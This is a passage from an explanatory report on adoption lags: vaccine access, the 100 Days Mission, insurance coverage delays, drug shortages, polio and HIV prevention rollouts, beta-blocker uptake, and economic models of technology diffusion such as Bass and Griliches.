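
Half of all Americans were fully vaccinated by early August 2021, about eight months after the first authorisation, which was almost as long as the human trials had taken.

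Most poor countries waited much longer for vaccines. Health workers had given about nine billion doses worldwide by the end of 2021. By then roughly three quarters of people in high-income countries had received at least one dose, compared with fewer than one in ten in low-income countries. Three years later the share in low-income countries was still about a third.

COVAX, the international scheme for sharing vaccines, aimed to distribute two billion doses by the end of 2021 but did not deliver its billionth until January 2022. It needed $6.4 billion for manufacturing and related work before the end of 2020 and did not get it in time, according to *International Collaboration to Ensure Equitable Access to Vaccines for COVID‐19*. Rich countries had already reserved most of the early supply, and in the spring of 2021 India stopped exports from COVAX's largest supplier to deal with its own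 epidemic. The Pfizer vaccine also had to be stored below −60°C until the last few days before use.

Oliver Watson and colleagues at Imperial College London, whose model Benjamin's group used, estimated that about 600,000 more people would have lived if every country had met the World Health Organization's target of vaccinating 40% of its population by the end of 2021. A University of Warwick group estimated that 1.3 million more would have lived if countries had shared all doses according to need. Both estimates depend on assumptions about how quickly poorer countries could have delivered the doses.

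### What other diseases could copy

Companies could overlap trials for any drug, but doing so is expensive. Suppose that 100 drugs enter phase II, that 29 succeed there, and that 53% of those win approval, as in the earlier table of AI-designed drugs. Phase III costs about $89 million per drug. A company that waits for phase II results pays for 29 phase III programmes, or $2.6 billion, while a company that starts all 100 early pays $8.9 billion. About 15 drugs win approval either way, so overlapping costs around $410 million more per approved drug, less whatever the company saves by stopping failed programmes early. In return, the company avoids a gap between phases that averaged 17 months. That could be worthwhile for a drug with very large sales, but not for most drugs.

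Governments could pay instead when a delay harms the public far more than the company. The case for this was unusually clear in 2020, because the pandemic was disrupting the whole economy.

High infection rates and a target as easy as the coronavirus are harder to reproduce. Most people's immune systems clear the coronavirus unaided, which suggested from the start that a vaccine could work. The immune system almost never clears HIV, and some $15 billion of research has not produced an effective HIV vaccine, so there is no working candidate that overlapping trials could bring to people sooner.

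The preparatory research is the easiest part to repeat. Corbett and colleagues recommend studying a representative virus from each of the 24 other virus families known to infect humans, as they did with MERS for coronaviruses.

### The 100 Days Mission

The 100 Days Mission aims to run the stages at the same time and finish faster, with tests, treatments and vaccines ready within 100 days of recognising a pandemic threat. CEPI, an international fund for vaccines against epidemics, developed the idea in 2021, and the G7 governments endorsed it. Using a 2024 model, Gregory Barnsley and colleagues estimated that meeting the 100-day target would have prevented about 8 million more deaths from Covid-19. *100-Day Mission for Future Pandemic Vaccines* uses the same model.

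Moderna gave its first human dose on day 66. To meet the 100-day target, it would have had 34 days for all its human testing, and two doses four weeks apart would have taken 28 of them, leaving too little time for a large efficacy trial. The plan therefore depends on testing related vaccines before the outbreak, granting the first authorisation on antibody levels (a surrogate endpoint), and proving protection later. That may be a reasonable risk for a familiar type of virus, but with an unfamiliar one, researchers may not know which antibodies protect people.

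Two outbreaks have tested parts of the idea. *Fast-Tracking Vaccine Manufacturing* reports that in 2024, health workers in Rwanda began receiving an experimental vaccine against Marburg virus, a relative of Ebola, within ten days of the outbreak's declaration. The Sabin Vaccine Institute already had a candidate and supplied more than 2,700 doses. In early 2025, Uganda began a trial of a vaccine against Sudan ebolavirus four days after declaring an outbreak. Both outbreaks ended with too few infections to show whether the vaccines worked.

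The 100-day target is "not yet achievable in many areas", according to the International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat's *100 Days Mission Implementation Report* (2026). Research funding fell again in the 2024 financial year, and the United States and several European countries made deeper cuts in 2025. The US government closed its research centres for antiviral drugs and Project NextGen, its programme for better Covid-19 vaccines. In August 2025 it cancelled about $500 million of vaccine projects based on mRNA, the technology behind the 2020 record. Most treatments in development are still at an early stage.

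Nine African countries now have drug regulators that meet the World Health Organization's standard for a stable, well-functioning system, and Rwanda has written the mission into its national plan. CEPI and others are using AI to design vaccines. This could help most with viruses that nobody has studied closely, since for Covid-19 the design took only days. The secretariat that tracks the mission is due to close in March 2027, and its partners have not yet agreed who will take over.

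## From approval to patients: payment, production, delivery and medical practice

An approved medicine reaches patients only if someone pays for it, factories make enough of it, health workers deliver it and doctors choose to prescribe it. Rich countries could start using Covid-19 vaccines within days of approval because they had already bought them. For most products, deciding whether to pay can take longer than the regulator's review.

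### Who decides to pay

Medicare, the US government's health insurance for people over 65, strongly influences private insurers, which often make their decisions after it does. Before Medicare routinely pays for a new device, the device needs coverage, a billing code and a price. Officials or their contractors decide on coverage by judging whether the device is "reasonable and necessary", the legal standard. Creating a billing code takes 12 to 15 months. Officials start only three or four national coverage decisions a year, so many companies instead apply to the contractors that handle claims in each region, or rely on a new code as a sign that Medicare will pay. Until Medicare pays routinely, contractors may judge claims one at a time, and patients are more likely to have to pay themselves.

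*Time From Authorization by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Sexton, Perl and colleagues, 2023) followed 281 devices and diagnostic tests that the FDA authorised from 2016 to 2019. Medicare does not pay directly for 110 of them, such as surgical supplies, and another 107 fitted existing codes and rules. The remaining 64, fewer than a quarter of the total, needed new coverage. Of these, 11% had it after one year, 25% after three years and 41% after five. The median wait for the 64 was 5.7 years, but that figure is uncertain because only 28 had coverage when the study ended in December 2022.

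Devices with strong trials behind them did not clearly get Medicare coverage sooner. At three years, about a quarter of devices had coverage, with or without such trials. At five years, 49% of the better-tested devices had coverage, compared with 28% of the others, but the numbers were too small to rule out chance. Company size mattered much more. After five years, 68% of large manufacturers' devices had coverage, compared with 19% of those from companies with fewer than 200 employees. Sexton and colleagues suggest that large companies can afford specialists who know the process. Much of the delay therefore seems to be waiting rather than time Medicare spends finding out whether the devices work.

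Some caution is still reasonable, since many trials include few people as old or as ill as Medicare's patients. In January 2021 the government published a rule that would have given breakthrough devices up to four years of automatic Medicare coverage. The rule was repealed before it took effect, partly because of this gap in trial evidence, according to *Regulatory landscape of accelerated approval pathways for medical devices*.

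Coverage decisions usually come faster for drugs. The private plans that run Medicare's pharmacy benefit normally decide within 180 days whether to cover a new drug. But each insurer keeps its own rules, and few of those rules change automatically when the FDA changes a drug's approved uses. *The timeliness of health plan drug coverage policy changes* examined 1,279 insurer policies on drugs whose labels the FDA revised between 2019 and 2022, and only one in eight simply deferred to the label.

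One agency approves new medicines for the whole European Union, but each country decides whether to pay for them. EFPIA's *Root causes of unavailability and delay* puts the average time from approval to public reimbursement at 597 days, ranging from 158 in Germany to 1,110 in Romania. Germany is quick because its insurers pay from launch and negotiate the price afterwards. EFPIA's *European Access Hurdles Portal* reports that European approval came an average of 252 days after American approval for drugs approved between 2021 and mid-2024. Adding the averages gives a rough wait after American approval of just over a year in Germany and three and three-quarter years in Romania.

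The average wait across 36 European countries has grown to 607 days, up from 509 in the 2019 survey, according to OHE's *How long are patients WAITing for new treatments?* EFPIA represents drug companies, which want faster decisions and higher prices. Companies cause some of the delay themselves, often applying late in poorer countries because other governments use the low prices there as a benchmark in their own negotiations. Coverage has also narrowed, with 28% of new medicines fully publicly reimbursed in 2025, compared with 42% in 2019, according to Euronews (2026).

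### Making enough of a weight-loss drug

When payment is slow, few patients can ask for a product, so a lack of factory capacity can go unnoticed. With the GLP-1 drugs, which imitate a gut hormone that reduces appetite, demand came first. In the main obesity trial of semaglutide, people on the drug lost about 15% of their weight in 68 weeks, compared with about 2% on placebo. The FDA approved Wegovy, Novo Nordisk's version for obesity, in June 2021. Within five weeks, weekly prescriptions matched the level that the company's previous obesity drug had taken four years to reach.

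The capacity to fill syringes ran short first. In December 2021 a contractor that filled them for Wegovy stopped deliveries because of problems with its manufacturing standards, and in 2022 the FDA put semaglutide on its shortage list.

Biological medicines are slow to scale up. Chemists make most pills through a fixed series of reactions, but semaglutide starts as a protein fragment that modified yeast produces in large tanks. Workers purify the fragment, attach a fatty chain that keeps it in the body for about a week, and send it to a sterile plant that fills injection pens. Small changes in temperature or nutrients can alter what living cells make, so the manufacturer must show that a new production line yields the same substance as the old one. Regulators approve the factory and the process along with the drug, so a company that wants to use another factory must make test batches there,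 compare them with the original, and often wait for an inspection.

Novo Nordisk spent heavily to catch up. Its capital spending rose from about 12 billion Danish kroner in 2022 to 47 billion (roughly $7 billion) in 2024. In June 2024 it announced a $4.1 billion filling plant in North Carolina, to be finished in stages between 2027 and 2029. In December 2024 it paid $11 billion for three filling plants that were already running.

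Supply caught up before most of this money could have an effect. The FDA declared an end to the shortage of tirzepatide, a rival drug from Eli Lilly, in October 2024, and to the shortage of semaglutide in February 2025, three years and eight months after Wegovy's approval. The extra doses came mainly from expansions that the companies had begun earlier. During the shortage, Novo Nordisk rationed Wegovy. In May 2023 it halved the American supply of starter doses so that existing patients could continue treatment. American rules allow pharmacies to mix their own copies of a drug during a shortage, and online clinics sold these copies to many patients.

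The shortage might have lasted much longer if more people had been able to pay. About 40% of American adults have obesity, far more people than the factories could have supplied. But Wegovy's list price was about $1,350 a month, and American law bars Medicare's drug benefit from covering drugs used only for weight loss. The government did not announce a way around the ban until November 2025.

Lilly prepared differently for its next obesity drug, orforglipron, a small molecule that a chemical plant can make and press into pills without yeast or sterile filling. By the end of 2024, before applying for approval, the company had already made more than $500 million worth of inventory, mostly of this drug. Lilly took the financial risk of early production itself, whereas governments had paid for it with the Covid-19 vaccines.

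### Polio, 71 years after the vaccine

American regulators licensed Jonas Salk's polio vaccine in April 1955. An oral vaccine, which costs little and needs no needle, followed in the early 1960s. In 1988 polio was still paralysing about 350,000 people a year in 125 countries, and the world's governments agreed to eradicate it by 2000. Cases have since fallen by more than 99.9%, but the wild virus still circulates in Afghanistan and Pakistan.

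| Wild polio cases | Afghanistan | Pakistan | World |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2 | 20 | 30 |
| 2023 | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| 2024 | 25 | 74 | 99 |
| 2025 | 21 | 31 | 52 |
| 2026 so far | 42 | 12 | at least 54 |

The Afghan figure for 2026 runs to 25 October, according to ABC Color's *Los talibanes vacunan a 12,8 millones de niños contra la polio* (2026). Pakistan's 12th case came in December, according to BolNews' *New Polio Case Confirmed in Bannu* (2026). The world has therefore already passed last year's total, though health agencies had aimed to stop the virus spreading by 2026, according to WHO's *Statement of the Forty-fifth Meeting of the Polio IHR Emergency Committee* (2026). Only about one infection in 200 causes paralysis, so 54 cases suggest around 11,000 infections. The table also leaves out paralysis caused by strains descended from the live oral vaccine, which can spread where few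 children are immune.

Reaching every child several times is now harder than maintaining the cold chain, the series of freezers and iceboxes that keeps a vaccine cold from the factory to the child. Repeated visits are needed because one dose often does not protect and new children are born every day. To keep the oral vaccine cold, national stores hold it at about −20°C and health workers carry it on ice. Since the 1990s, each vial has had a label that darkens with heat, so workers can see when to throw the vial away.

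In Afghanistan, the Taliban stopped house-to-house polio vaccination in September 2024, and parents now have to take their children to mosques and other fixed sites. Kamal Shah, a former UNICEF official, told VOA (*Polio vaccination campaign begins in Afghanistan, as cases surge*, 2026) that this is one reason for the rise in cases, along with malnutrition and a lack of women vaccinators. Pakistan kept vaccinating door to door, and its cases fell from 74 to 12 over the same period. However, Afghanistan had already confirmed 18 of its 25 cases for 2024 by the time of the ban, so the ban cannot explain the whole rise. Afghan officials blame refugees returning from Pakistan, according to Xinhua's *Afghanistan registers 6 new polio cases* (2026). That is hard to reconcile with Pakistan's falling numbers, although returning children are more likely to have missed their vaccinations.

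Pakistan's progress against polio has taken a great deal of work. Its campaign in early November sent more than 200,000 health workers to vaccinate 24 million children in a week, according to Arab News' *Pakistan reports ninth polio case of 2026 as vaccination drive continues* (2026). Some parents refuse the vaccine, and armed groups attack the teams. IANS's *Pakistan reports 11th polio case in 2026 from Khyber Pakhtunkhwa* (2026) describes three attacks on consecutive days that month, in which gunmen kidnapped four vaccinators and a supervisor and killed two police officers on their way to guard a team. Distrust deepened after 2011, when news broke that the CIA had used a sham hepatitis vaccination drive in its search for Osama bin Laden. The next year, militant commanders banned polio vaccination in parts of the north-west.

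### Lenacapavir and the gap between rich and poor countries

Poor countries have usually waited years for new HIV medicines. Combination treatment cut deaths in rich countries from 1996, but large treatment programmes in Africa began only around 2004. The FDA approved a daily pill to prevent HIV in 2012, and South Africa began offering it in 2016. Lenacapavir, the injection that Zambia's regulator approved so quickly, reached Africa in November 2025, five months after the FDA approved it.

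Lenacapavir is easier to deliver than most vaccines. It needs no refrigeration, and people need only two visits a year to stay protected. In one trial, none of the 2,134 young women and girls who received it caught HIV. In a second trial, among men and gender-diverse people, 2 of the 2,179 who received it caught HIV, compared with 9 of the 1,086 who took daily pills. The rate was 89% lower with lenacapavir, according to Daily Maverick's *Lenacapavir rollout a major HIV milestone* (2026).

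Generic production also began early. Gilead, which developed lenacapavir, licensed six generic manufacturers eight months before the FDA approved the drug, according to WPXI's *A generic HIV prevention drug arrives in Zambia*. The first generic doses reached Zambia on 25 November 2026, and The Global Fund's *First Deliveries of Generic Lenacapavir for HIV Prevention Arrive in Countries* (2026) says that Zimbabwe will receive some early in 2027. The generic costs about $40 per person a year, while the branded drug's American price is about $28,000. African programmes never paid the American price because Gilead sold them its own version without profit, but the company could not make enough to meet demand.

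The price matters because many people who take a preventive drug would not have been infected without it. allAfrica's *How Nurses Are Learning to Administer the New HIV Prevention Injection* (2026) cites a model in which 1.4 million South Africans start lenacapavir each year and about 32,200 infections are avoided annually, or one for every 43 people who start. If each of them takes it for a year, the drug costs about $1,700 per infection avoided at the generic price and $1.2 million at the American price.

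Use has grown much more slowly than the early deliveries might suggest. More than 189,000 people in 10 countries had received a first injection by late November 2026, according to *Cost of new HIV prevention jab that has finally landed in Africa*. The target is three million by the end of 2028. South Africa, which had about 140,000 new infections in 2025, launched the drug at 360 public clinics in June. Nurses had to complete a course and learn to handle an unusually thick liquid, and some practised with cooking oil.

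About 22,000 South Africans started the injections between 7 September and 8 October. At that rate about 260,000 would start in a year, less than a fifth of the 1.4 million in the model. Some of them may not return for a second injection. The first patients in the national programme are due for theirs this month, and it won't be clear until then how many remain protected.

The adoption lag for lenacapavir has almost closed, but the gap in how many people use the drug is still wide. It may stay wide because the United States has cut the foreign aid that pays for much of Africa's HIV care. Gilead's licences also bar generic manufacturers from selling in some middle-income countries, including Argentina, Brazil, Mexico and Peru, which hosted part of the second trial.

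### Why doctors were slow to prescribe beta-blockers

Even a cheap drug that every pharmacy stocks can take decades to reach most of the patients who need it. Beta-blockers, which slow the heart and reduce the oxygen it uses, cost pennies a dose. Trials in the early 1980s showed that they cut deaths after a heart attack by as much as 25%, according to *Technology Diffusion and Productivity Growth in Health Care* (Skinner and Staiger, 2015). Yet in 2000 and 2001, only 68% of patients received them in the median American state.

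Medical schools had taught that slowing a weak heart was dangerous, so many doctors avoided beta-blockers in patients with any sign of heart failure. *Beta-blockers in post-acute myocardial infarction patients* describes interviews with German health professionals, some of whom worried about side effects, while others doubted that the oldest patients would benefit. Some doctors did not know the guidelines well. Since the patents had expired, no company had much reason to advertise the drugs.

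Skinner and Staiger, two economists at Dartmouth College, wanted to know how much such delays cost patients. They used the records of 2.8 million Medicare patients who had heart attacks between 1986 and 2004. In their model, a hospital closes a fixed share *p* of the remaining gap each year, so that after *n* years the share of suitable patients who get a treatment is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

A hospital with a *p* of 20% treats 89% of suitable patients after ten years, and one with a *p* of 5% treats 40%. The untreated shares for every year add up to (1 − *p*)/*p*, which is the number of years by which the hospital trails the best possible practice. The first hospital trails by 4 years and the second by 19, and the second never catches up if new treatments keep arriving at a steady pace.

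Researchers estimated how quickly each hospital adopted new heart attack treatments from its use of beta-blockers, aspirin and prompt treatment to reopen the blocked artery. One-year survival was nearly three percentage points higher at fast hospitals than at slow ones, a gap equal to almost a third of the total improvement over the 18 years studied. Survival improved three times as much at hospitals that sped up as at those that slowed down. The study could not assign hospitals to be fast or slow, so some of the difference may reflect other strengths of the fast hospitals, such as better nursing.

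Among hospitals equally quick to adopt good treatments, those that spent more saved only slightly more lives, even though Medicare spending per person varied widely, from $6,911 in La Crosse, Wisconsin, to $13,824 in McAllen, Texas, in 2010. In an earlier paper, Skinner and Staiger found that states whose farmers were quick to plant hybrid corn in the 1930s and 1940s were also quick to use beta-blockers. They linked early adoption of both to education and to strong social ties, through which people hear about new methods from those they trust.

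### What raised their use

By the 1990s, guidelines recommended beta-blockers after a heart attack, but advice alone does little to change how doctors treat patients. Cochrane, an organisation that pools medical studies, found that sending doctors printed guidance raised the share of patients who received the recommended care by only a few percentage points. Regular reports to doctors on their own performance raised it by about four points.

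Public comparison seems to have done more. In 1996 the National Committee for Quality Assurance, which rates American health plans, began to report what share of each plan's heart attack patients left hospital with a beta-blocker prescription. The average rose from about 62% to more than 95% in ten years, and the committee then retired the measure because the plans had so little room left to improve. The figures exclude patients for whom the drugs were unsafe, so they are higher than those for Medicare. Newer guidelines and further trials appeared in the same years, so the whole rise can't be attributed to the measure.

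Paying for performance had a smaller effect. Peter Lindenauer and colleagues compared 207 American hospitals that could earn a bonus of 1% or 2% for good care with 406 that only had to publish their results. Over two years, the bonus hospitals improved by 2.6 to 4.1 percentage points more than the others on measures that included beta-blocker use. A later study of the same scheme found no effect on deaths.

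Hospitals can also make the drug part of routine care. *The Appropriate Utilization of Beta-Blockers in Acute Coronary Syndrome Patients* reports that appropriate use rose from 74.5% to 92.7% after a programme of standard protocols and staff education. Staff learned, for example, to recheck patients whose blood pressure was too low for the drug on arrival. This was a before-and-after comparison, so other changes may have contributed.

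### Treatments that spread too early

Fast adoption helps patients only if the treatment works. In the 1980s and 1990s, many doctors prescribed hormones to women after menopause partly to prevent heart disease, because women who took them had fewer heart attacks. By around 2000, Americans were filling about 90 million hormone prescriptions a year. Then a trial randomly assigned 16,608 women to a combination of two hormones or a placebo. The investigators stopped it early, in July 2002, after finding more heart attacks, strokes and breast cancers among the women on hormones. The women who had chosen hormones in earlier studies were already healthier and better off.

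Prescriptions for hormone therapy fell by more than a third within about a year, much faster than beta-blocker use had risen. Later analyses suggested that the risks were lower for women who started near menopause, so some women probably gave up a treatment that would have helped them. The warnings that the FDA removed under Makary dated from this trial.

Hospitals also differ in how quickly they drop treatments. Skinner and Staiger found that hospitals quick to use aspirin and beta-blockers also tended to be quick to stop giving lidocaine, the heart drug that had spread without good evidence. Other hospitals kept using lidocaine and took up expensive surgery of less certain value. The slow hospitals therefore seem to have been worse at learning which treatments worked, not simply more cautious about new things.

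Some heart attack patients may no longer need beta-blockers. The original trials took place before hospitals routinely reopened blocked arteries, a treatment that leaves many patients with less heart damage. In Sweden, 9,728 of 10,926 eligible patients whose hearts still pumped normally received beta-blockers between 2011 and 2017, according to *Prospective benchmarking of an observational analysis in the SWEDEHEART registry*. In 2024, a randomised trial of about 5,000 such patients, most of them Swedish, found that 7.9% of those on beta-blockers died or had another heart attack, compared with 8.3% of those without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A Danish and Norwegian trial found a modest benefit the next year, but it included patients with slightly weakened hearts.

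Some Swedish doctors had begun to change their practice long before. *β-blockers after myocardial infarction and 1-year clinical outcome* (Hagsund, Olsson and colleagues, 2020) reports that the share of heart attack patients leaving Helsingborg's hospital with a beta-blocker fell between 2011 and 2015. Sweden's national register counted the prescription as a key sign of good care throughout that time.

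## How adoption spreads, and how long it has taken since 1800

The share of people or firms using a successful technology usually rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again when few non-users remain, so its graph is S-shaped. This can happen because people copy those who have already adopted, or because each waits until the technology is worth its cost to them. Advertising and demonstrations help most when people are copying, and price cuts help most when they are waiting.

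### Copying other adopters

In the contagion model, people adopt a technology after learning about it from someone who has it. Adoption starts slowly because there are few adopters to learn from, and slows again at the end because few people are left to persuade.

In 1969 the marketing professor Frank Bass put this idea into an equation that companies still use to forecast sales:

dF/dt = (p + qF)(1 − F)

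Here *F* is the share of eventual adopters who have adopted by time *t*, so 1 − *F* is the share who have not. Each person who has not adopted has a yearly chance *p* of doing so whatever other people do, perhaps because of an advertisement. They also have a yearly chance *qF* of adopting because others have, which grows with the number of adopters. Multiplying the total chance, *p* + *qF*, by 1 − *F* gives the speed of adoption, dF/dt.

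Suppose *p* is 0.03 and *q* is 0.38, close to the averages researchers have found for consumer products. At launch, people adopt at a rate of 3% of the market a year. After two years *F* is 9%, and each remaining person's yearly chance of adopting has doubled to 6%. By year six the chance is 20%, and with 56% of people remaining, the rate is 11% of the market a year. By year ten the chance is 34%, but only 19% of people remain, so the rate has fallen to 6%. The rate peaks after ln(*q*/*p*)/(*p* + *q*) years, which is 2.54/0.41, or 6.2 years. In total, about a fifth of people adopt independently and the rest follow others.

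If *p* is zero, the equation gives the logistic curve, the standard S-curve in statistics, but adoption spreads only if someone has already adopted. If *q* is zero, nobody copies anyone and there is no slow start. Skinner and Staiger's model, in which each hospital closes a fixed share of its remaining gap every year, is a version of Bass's equation with *q* set to zero.

### Waiting until it pays

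In the threshold model, everyone may know about the technology from the first day. Each person or firm adopts when its own gain exceeds the cost, and some gain more than others. A machine that saves an hour per acre is worth more to a large farm than to a small one.

Suppose a new machine would be worth an average of $10,000 a year to each farm in a group. The gains follow a bell curve, with about two thirds of farms between $7,500 and $12,500. The machine costs $16,000 a year to own and run when it first goes on sale, and the cost falls by $1,000 every year. At first only 1% of farms gain enough to make buying it worthwhile. Adoption speeds up as the cost falls toward the middle of the bell curve, where most farms are, and slows once only the farms with the least to gain remain.

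| Years after launch | Contagion model (*p* = 0.03, *q* = 0.38) | Threshold model (cost falls $1,000 a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1% |
| 2 | 9% | 5% |
| 4 | 23% | 21% |
| 6 | 44% | 50% |
| 8 | 65% | 79% |
| 10 | 81% | 95% |
| 12 | 91% | 99% |

A researcher with a few years of imperfect data could easily mistake one curve for the other. The models differ much more when prices change. If the price stops falling in year four, adoption in the threshold model stops at 21%, because every farm that would gain from the machine at $12,000 already has it. The contagion model doesn't include price, so adoption continues to 65% by year eight as existing users persuade others.

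The two models also differ on the effects of a one-day sale. Suppose the seller cuts the price by $2,000 for one day in year four. In the threshold model, adoption jumps from 21% to 50%. Nobody then buys for two years, until the regular price falls to the sale price, so the sale brings purchases forward but creates no lasting lead. In the contagion model, if the sale attracts as many extra buyers, they persuade others, and adoption stays about 2.7 years ahead of where it would have been.

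Most real cases involve both mechanisms. Doctors' doubts did more to slow beta-blockers, which were cheap, and price did more to slow Wegovy. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026) also describes models in which firms respond to their rivals. In these models, the gain from a technology may shrink as competitors adopt it, or the first firms to adopt may get an advantage that later ones cannot.

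### Hybrid corn in Iowa and Alabama

Zvi Griliches's *Hybrid Corn* (1957) is the classic study of how quickly a technology spreads. Breeders make hybrid corn by inbreeding plants for several years and then crossing unrelated lines. The best crosses yielded about 15% to 20% more than ordinary corn. In Iowa, the share of corn land planted with hybrids rose from 6% in 1935 to 90% in 1940. Southern states started later and took longer.

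Griliches fitted a logistic curve to the records of 31 states and 132 smaller districts:

P = K / (1 + e^−(a + bt))

*P* is the percentage of corn land planted with hybrids in year *t*, *K* is the ceiling at which it levels off, *b* sets the speed, and *a* sets the position of the curve in time. Rearranging gives ln(*P*/(*K* − *P*)) = *a* + *bt*, a straight line, so he could estimate *a* and *b* by ordinary regression after judging *K* from a graph. He used the logistic curve as a convenient summary, without claiming that farmers had to follow it. It let him describe each state with three numbers for when the spread began, how fast it went and the level at which it stopped.

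| | Iowa | Alabama |
|---|---|---|
| Year in which hybrids reached 10% of their ceiling | 1936 | 1948 |
| Speed (*b*) | 1.02 | 0.51 |
| Years to go from 12% to 88% of the ceiling | 4 | 8 |
| Ceiling, as a share of corn land | 100% | 80% |

Alabama's farmers started late because they had to wait for suitable seed. A hybrid bred for Iowa does badly where the growing season and pests are different, so breeders had to develop new ones for each region. Griliches called hybrid corn "an invention of a method of inventing". Seed companies began where they could sell the most seed, so commercial production took off in the Corn Belt, although researchers had made the key breakthrough in Connecticut. Good hybrids for the South-East appeared only in the mid-1940s, partly because the region's public research stations had produced little before then.

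Once good seed was available, the speed of adoption depended largely on profit. Hybrids raised yields by a similar percentage everywhere, so they added more corn per acre where yields were already high. A 20% improvement adds nine bushels on an acre that yields 45, but only three on an acre that yields 15. Average yield and the amount of corn per farm together explained about two thirds of the variation in speed between states. In the same analysis, a 10% higher yield was associated with about 6% faster adoption.

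Higher profit could speed up adoption because it gives people more reason to act and because a larger gain is easier to see. Yields vary with weather and soil, so a farmer has to try new seed for a while to be sure it is better. With the same scatter in yields, it takes about nine times as many comparisons to detect a gain of three bushels as a gain of nine. The same rule applies to clinical trials. Farmers did test hybrid corn before relying on it. Griliches (1960), in *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation*, notes that almost none planted all their corn land with hybrids the first time they tried them.

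Profit also affected the ceilings. In western Nebraska, Kansas and South Dakota, hybrids levelled off at between 30% and 60% of corn land, because yields on much of the land were too low and too variable to repay the cost of the seed. This fits the threshold model, in which some people never adopt a technology because it never pays for them. Griliches expected the ceilings to change as breeders produced better hybrids.

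Edwin Mansfield later got similar results for twelve innovations in coal, steel, brewing and railways, most of which required new equipment. He found that the logistic curve fitted well, and that an innovation's profitability and the amount a firm had to spend to start using it explained most of the difference in speed.

### The sociologists' objection

Rural sociologists had studied hybrid corn before Griliches did, and they looked at individual farmers. Bryce Ryan and Neal Gross, for example, surveyed two Iowa communities. Researchers in this tradition explained early and late adoption by farmers' personality, education, wealth and social environment. If they were right, an explanation based on profit left out most of what went into a farmer's decision.

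Griliches tested one of their variables, an index of farm families' standard of living, and found that it did not significantly improve his explanation of the differences between states. He replied that education and personality may well determine which farmer on a road adopts first, but that such differences mostly cancel out across whole regions. He admitted that the two explanations were hard to separate, since "poor people and poor corn are very closely correlated in the United States". His best evidence came from the western edge of the Corn Belt, where corn was a poor crop and adoption was slow even though farmers were not especially poor.

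His reply explains how fast hybrid corn spread, but it does not settle the wider question. Skinner and Staiger found a link between early use of hybrid corn and early use of beta-blockers, which the profit from corn cannot easily explain.

Another challenge comes from Sutch (2008), who argues in *Henry Agard Wallace, the Iowa Corn Yield Tests* that the early hybrids had no clear economic advantage in 1936. He attributes much of the early adoption to a campaign by the US Department of Agriculture under Wallace, who had founded a leading hybrid seed company. The droughts of 1934 and 1936 then persuaded more farmers to switch. His argument bears more on how the spread began than on the contrast with Alabama, where good seed arrived a decade later. It suggests that farmers sometimes adopt because of what they hear, before the profit is certain.

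### Reading a lag from a curve

Researchers cannot usually repeat Griliches's study across the world, because few countries kept records of who had adopted what. Many did record totals, such as tonnes of steamships or kilowatt-hours of electricity, which combine the number of adopters with how much each one uses. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* that such totals do not follow a logistic curve. A household that already has a telephone can go on making more calls for decades, so the total can keep rising after the number of adopters levels off.

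*The Intensive Margin of Technology Adoption* plots telephone calls, relative to the size of the economy, for six countries from the United States to Burkina Faso. The curves look roughly the same shape, but shifted sideways and up or down. The sideways shift is the adoption lag, and the vertical shift reflects how intensively the country uses the technology.

In many countries, records of a technology's use start long after it arrived, so Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn estimated the arrival date from how growth in use slowed over time. In their model, use grows fastest just after arrival, when there are few versions of the technology and each new one adds a lot. After subtracting the effects of national income and the worldwide trend, the remaining growth rate is inversely proportional to the number of years since arrival. Suppose this rate is 4% a year in 1950 and 2% in 1970. It has halved,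 so the time since arrival must have doubled, which puts the arrival in 1930. If the technology was invented in 1900, the lag between invention and arrival is 30 years.

In the 2008 version of their study, Comin and Hobijn put the adoption of steam and motor ships at 1813 in the United States, 1868 in Argentina, 1901 in Japan and 1959 in Nigeria. They measured the delays from an American patent of 1788. Each adoption year is closer to an average over many versions of the technology than to the date of a country's first ship. Japanese companies, for example, were running steamships in the 1870s. The estimates assume that the underlying curve has the same shape in every country as in the United States.

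The method often fails. Comin and Hobijn discarded about a third of their estimates, mostly because these implied that a country had adopted a technology more than ten years before its invention. Civil wars and decolonisation had distorted some curves, and other records began too late to capture the bend in the curve.

### Forty-odd years on average

*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) applied the method to 15 technologies in 166 countries and found an average lag of 45 years. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (2022) used 25 technologies in 139 countries and found 42 years. Fink and colleagues at the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency, extended the list to 31 technologies in 139 countries and found 41 years. The estimates share a method and much of their data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

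The technologies vary widely around the average. The table gives Fink and colleagues' estimates for some of them. The intensity figures are adjusted for income and are percentages of the level in advanced economies.

| Technology | Year the clock starts | Average lag in years | Intensity in developing economies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam and motor ships | 1788 | 119 | 62% |
| Telegraph | 1835 | 51 | 72% |
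| Electricity | 1882 | 49 | 46% |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 | 24% |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 | 81% |
| Mobile phones | 1973 | 14 | 43% |
| Electric cars | 1973 | 37 | 76% |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 | 44% |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 | 135% |

Across all 31 technologies, intensity of use in developing economies averages 53% of the level in advanced economies. Adoption lags shrank by about 1.1% for each year later that a technology was invented, which halves them roughly every 62 years. They shrank faster in developing economies, so the gap in arrival times narrowed. But for technologies invented before 1990, the gap in intensity of use widened.

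Fink and colleagues find that intensity has begun to converge for technologies invented since 1990. That result is weak because it rests on three generations of mobile network, 2G, 3G and 4G. The data for these include everyone who lives within range of a signal, whether or not they own a phone or can afford to use it. Coverage is also uneven for the newest generation, 5G, which reached 12% of Africans and 74% of Europeans in 2023, according to WIPO's *World Intellectual Property Report 2026* (2026).

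Few of the mobile estimates passed the plausibility checks. For 2G, there was a usable lag for only 23 of the 110 countries with data. The paper's summary says that lags have fallen to 15 years for technologies since 2000, but the only two such technologies in its table are 3G, with a lag of 7 years, and 4G, with a lag of 2.

### Fifty years to cross one country

A technology can arrive in a country long before most of the country has it. In *The diffusion of new technologies*, Kalyani, Bloom and colleagues (2025) tracked how new technologies spread within the United States by looking for them in job advertisements.

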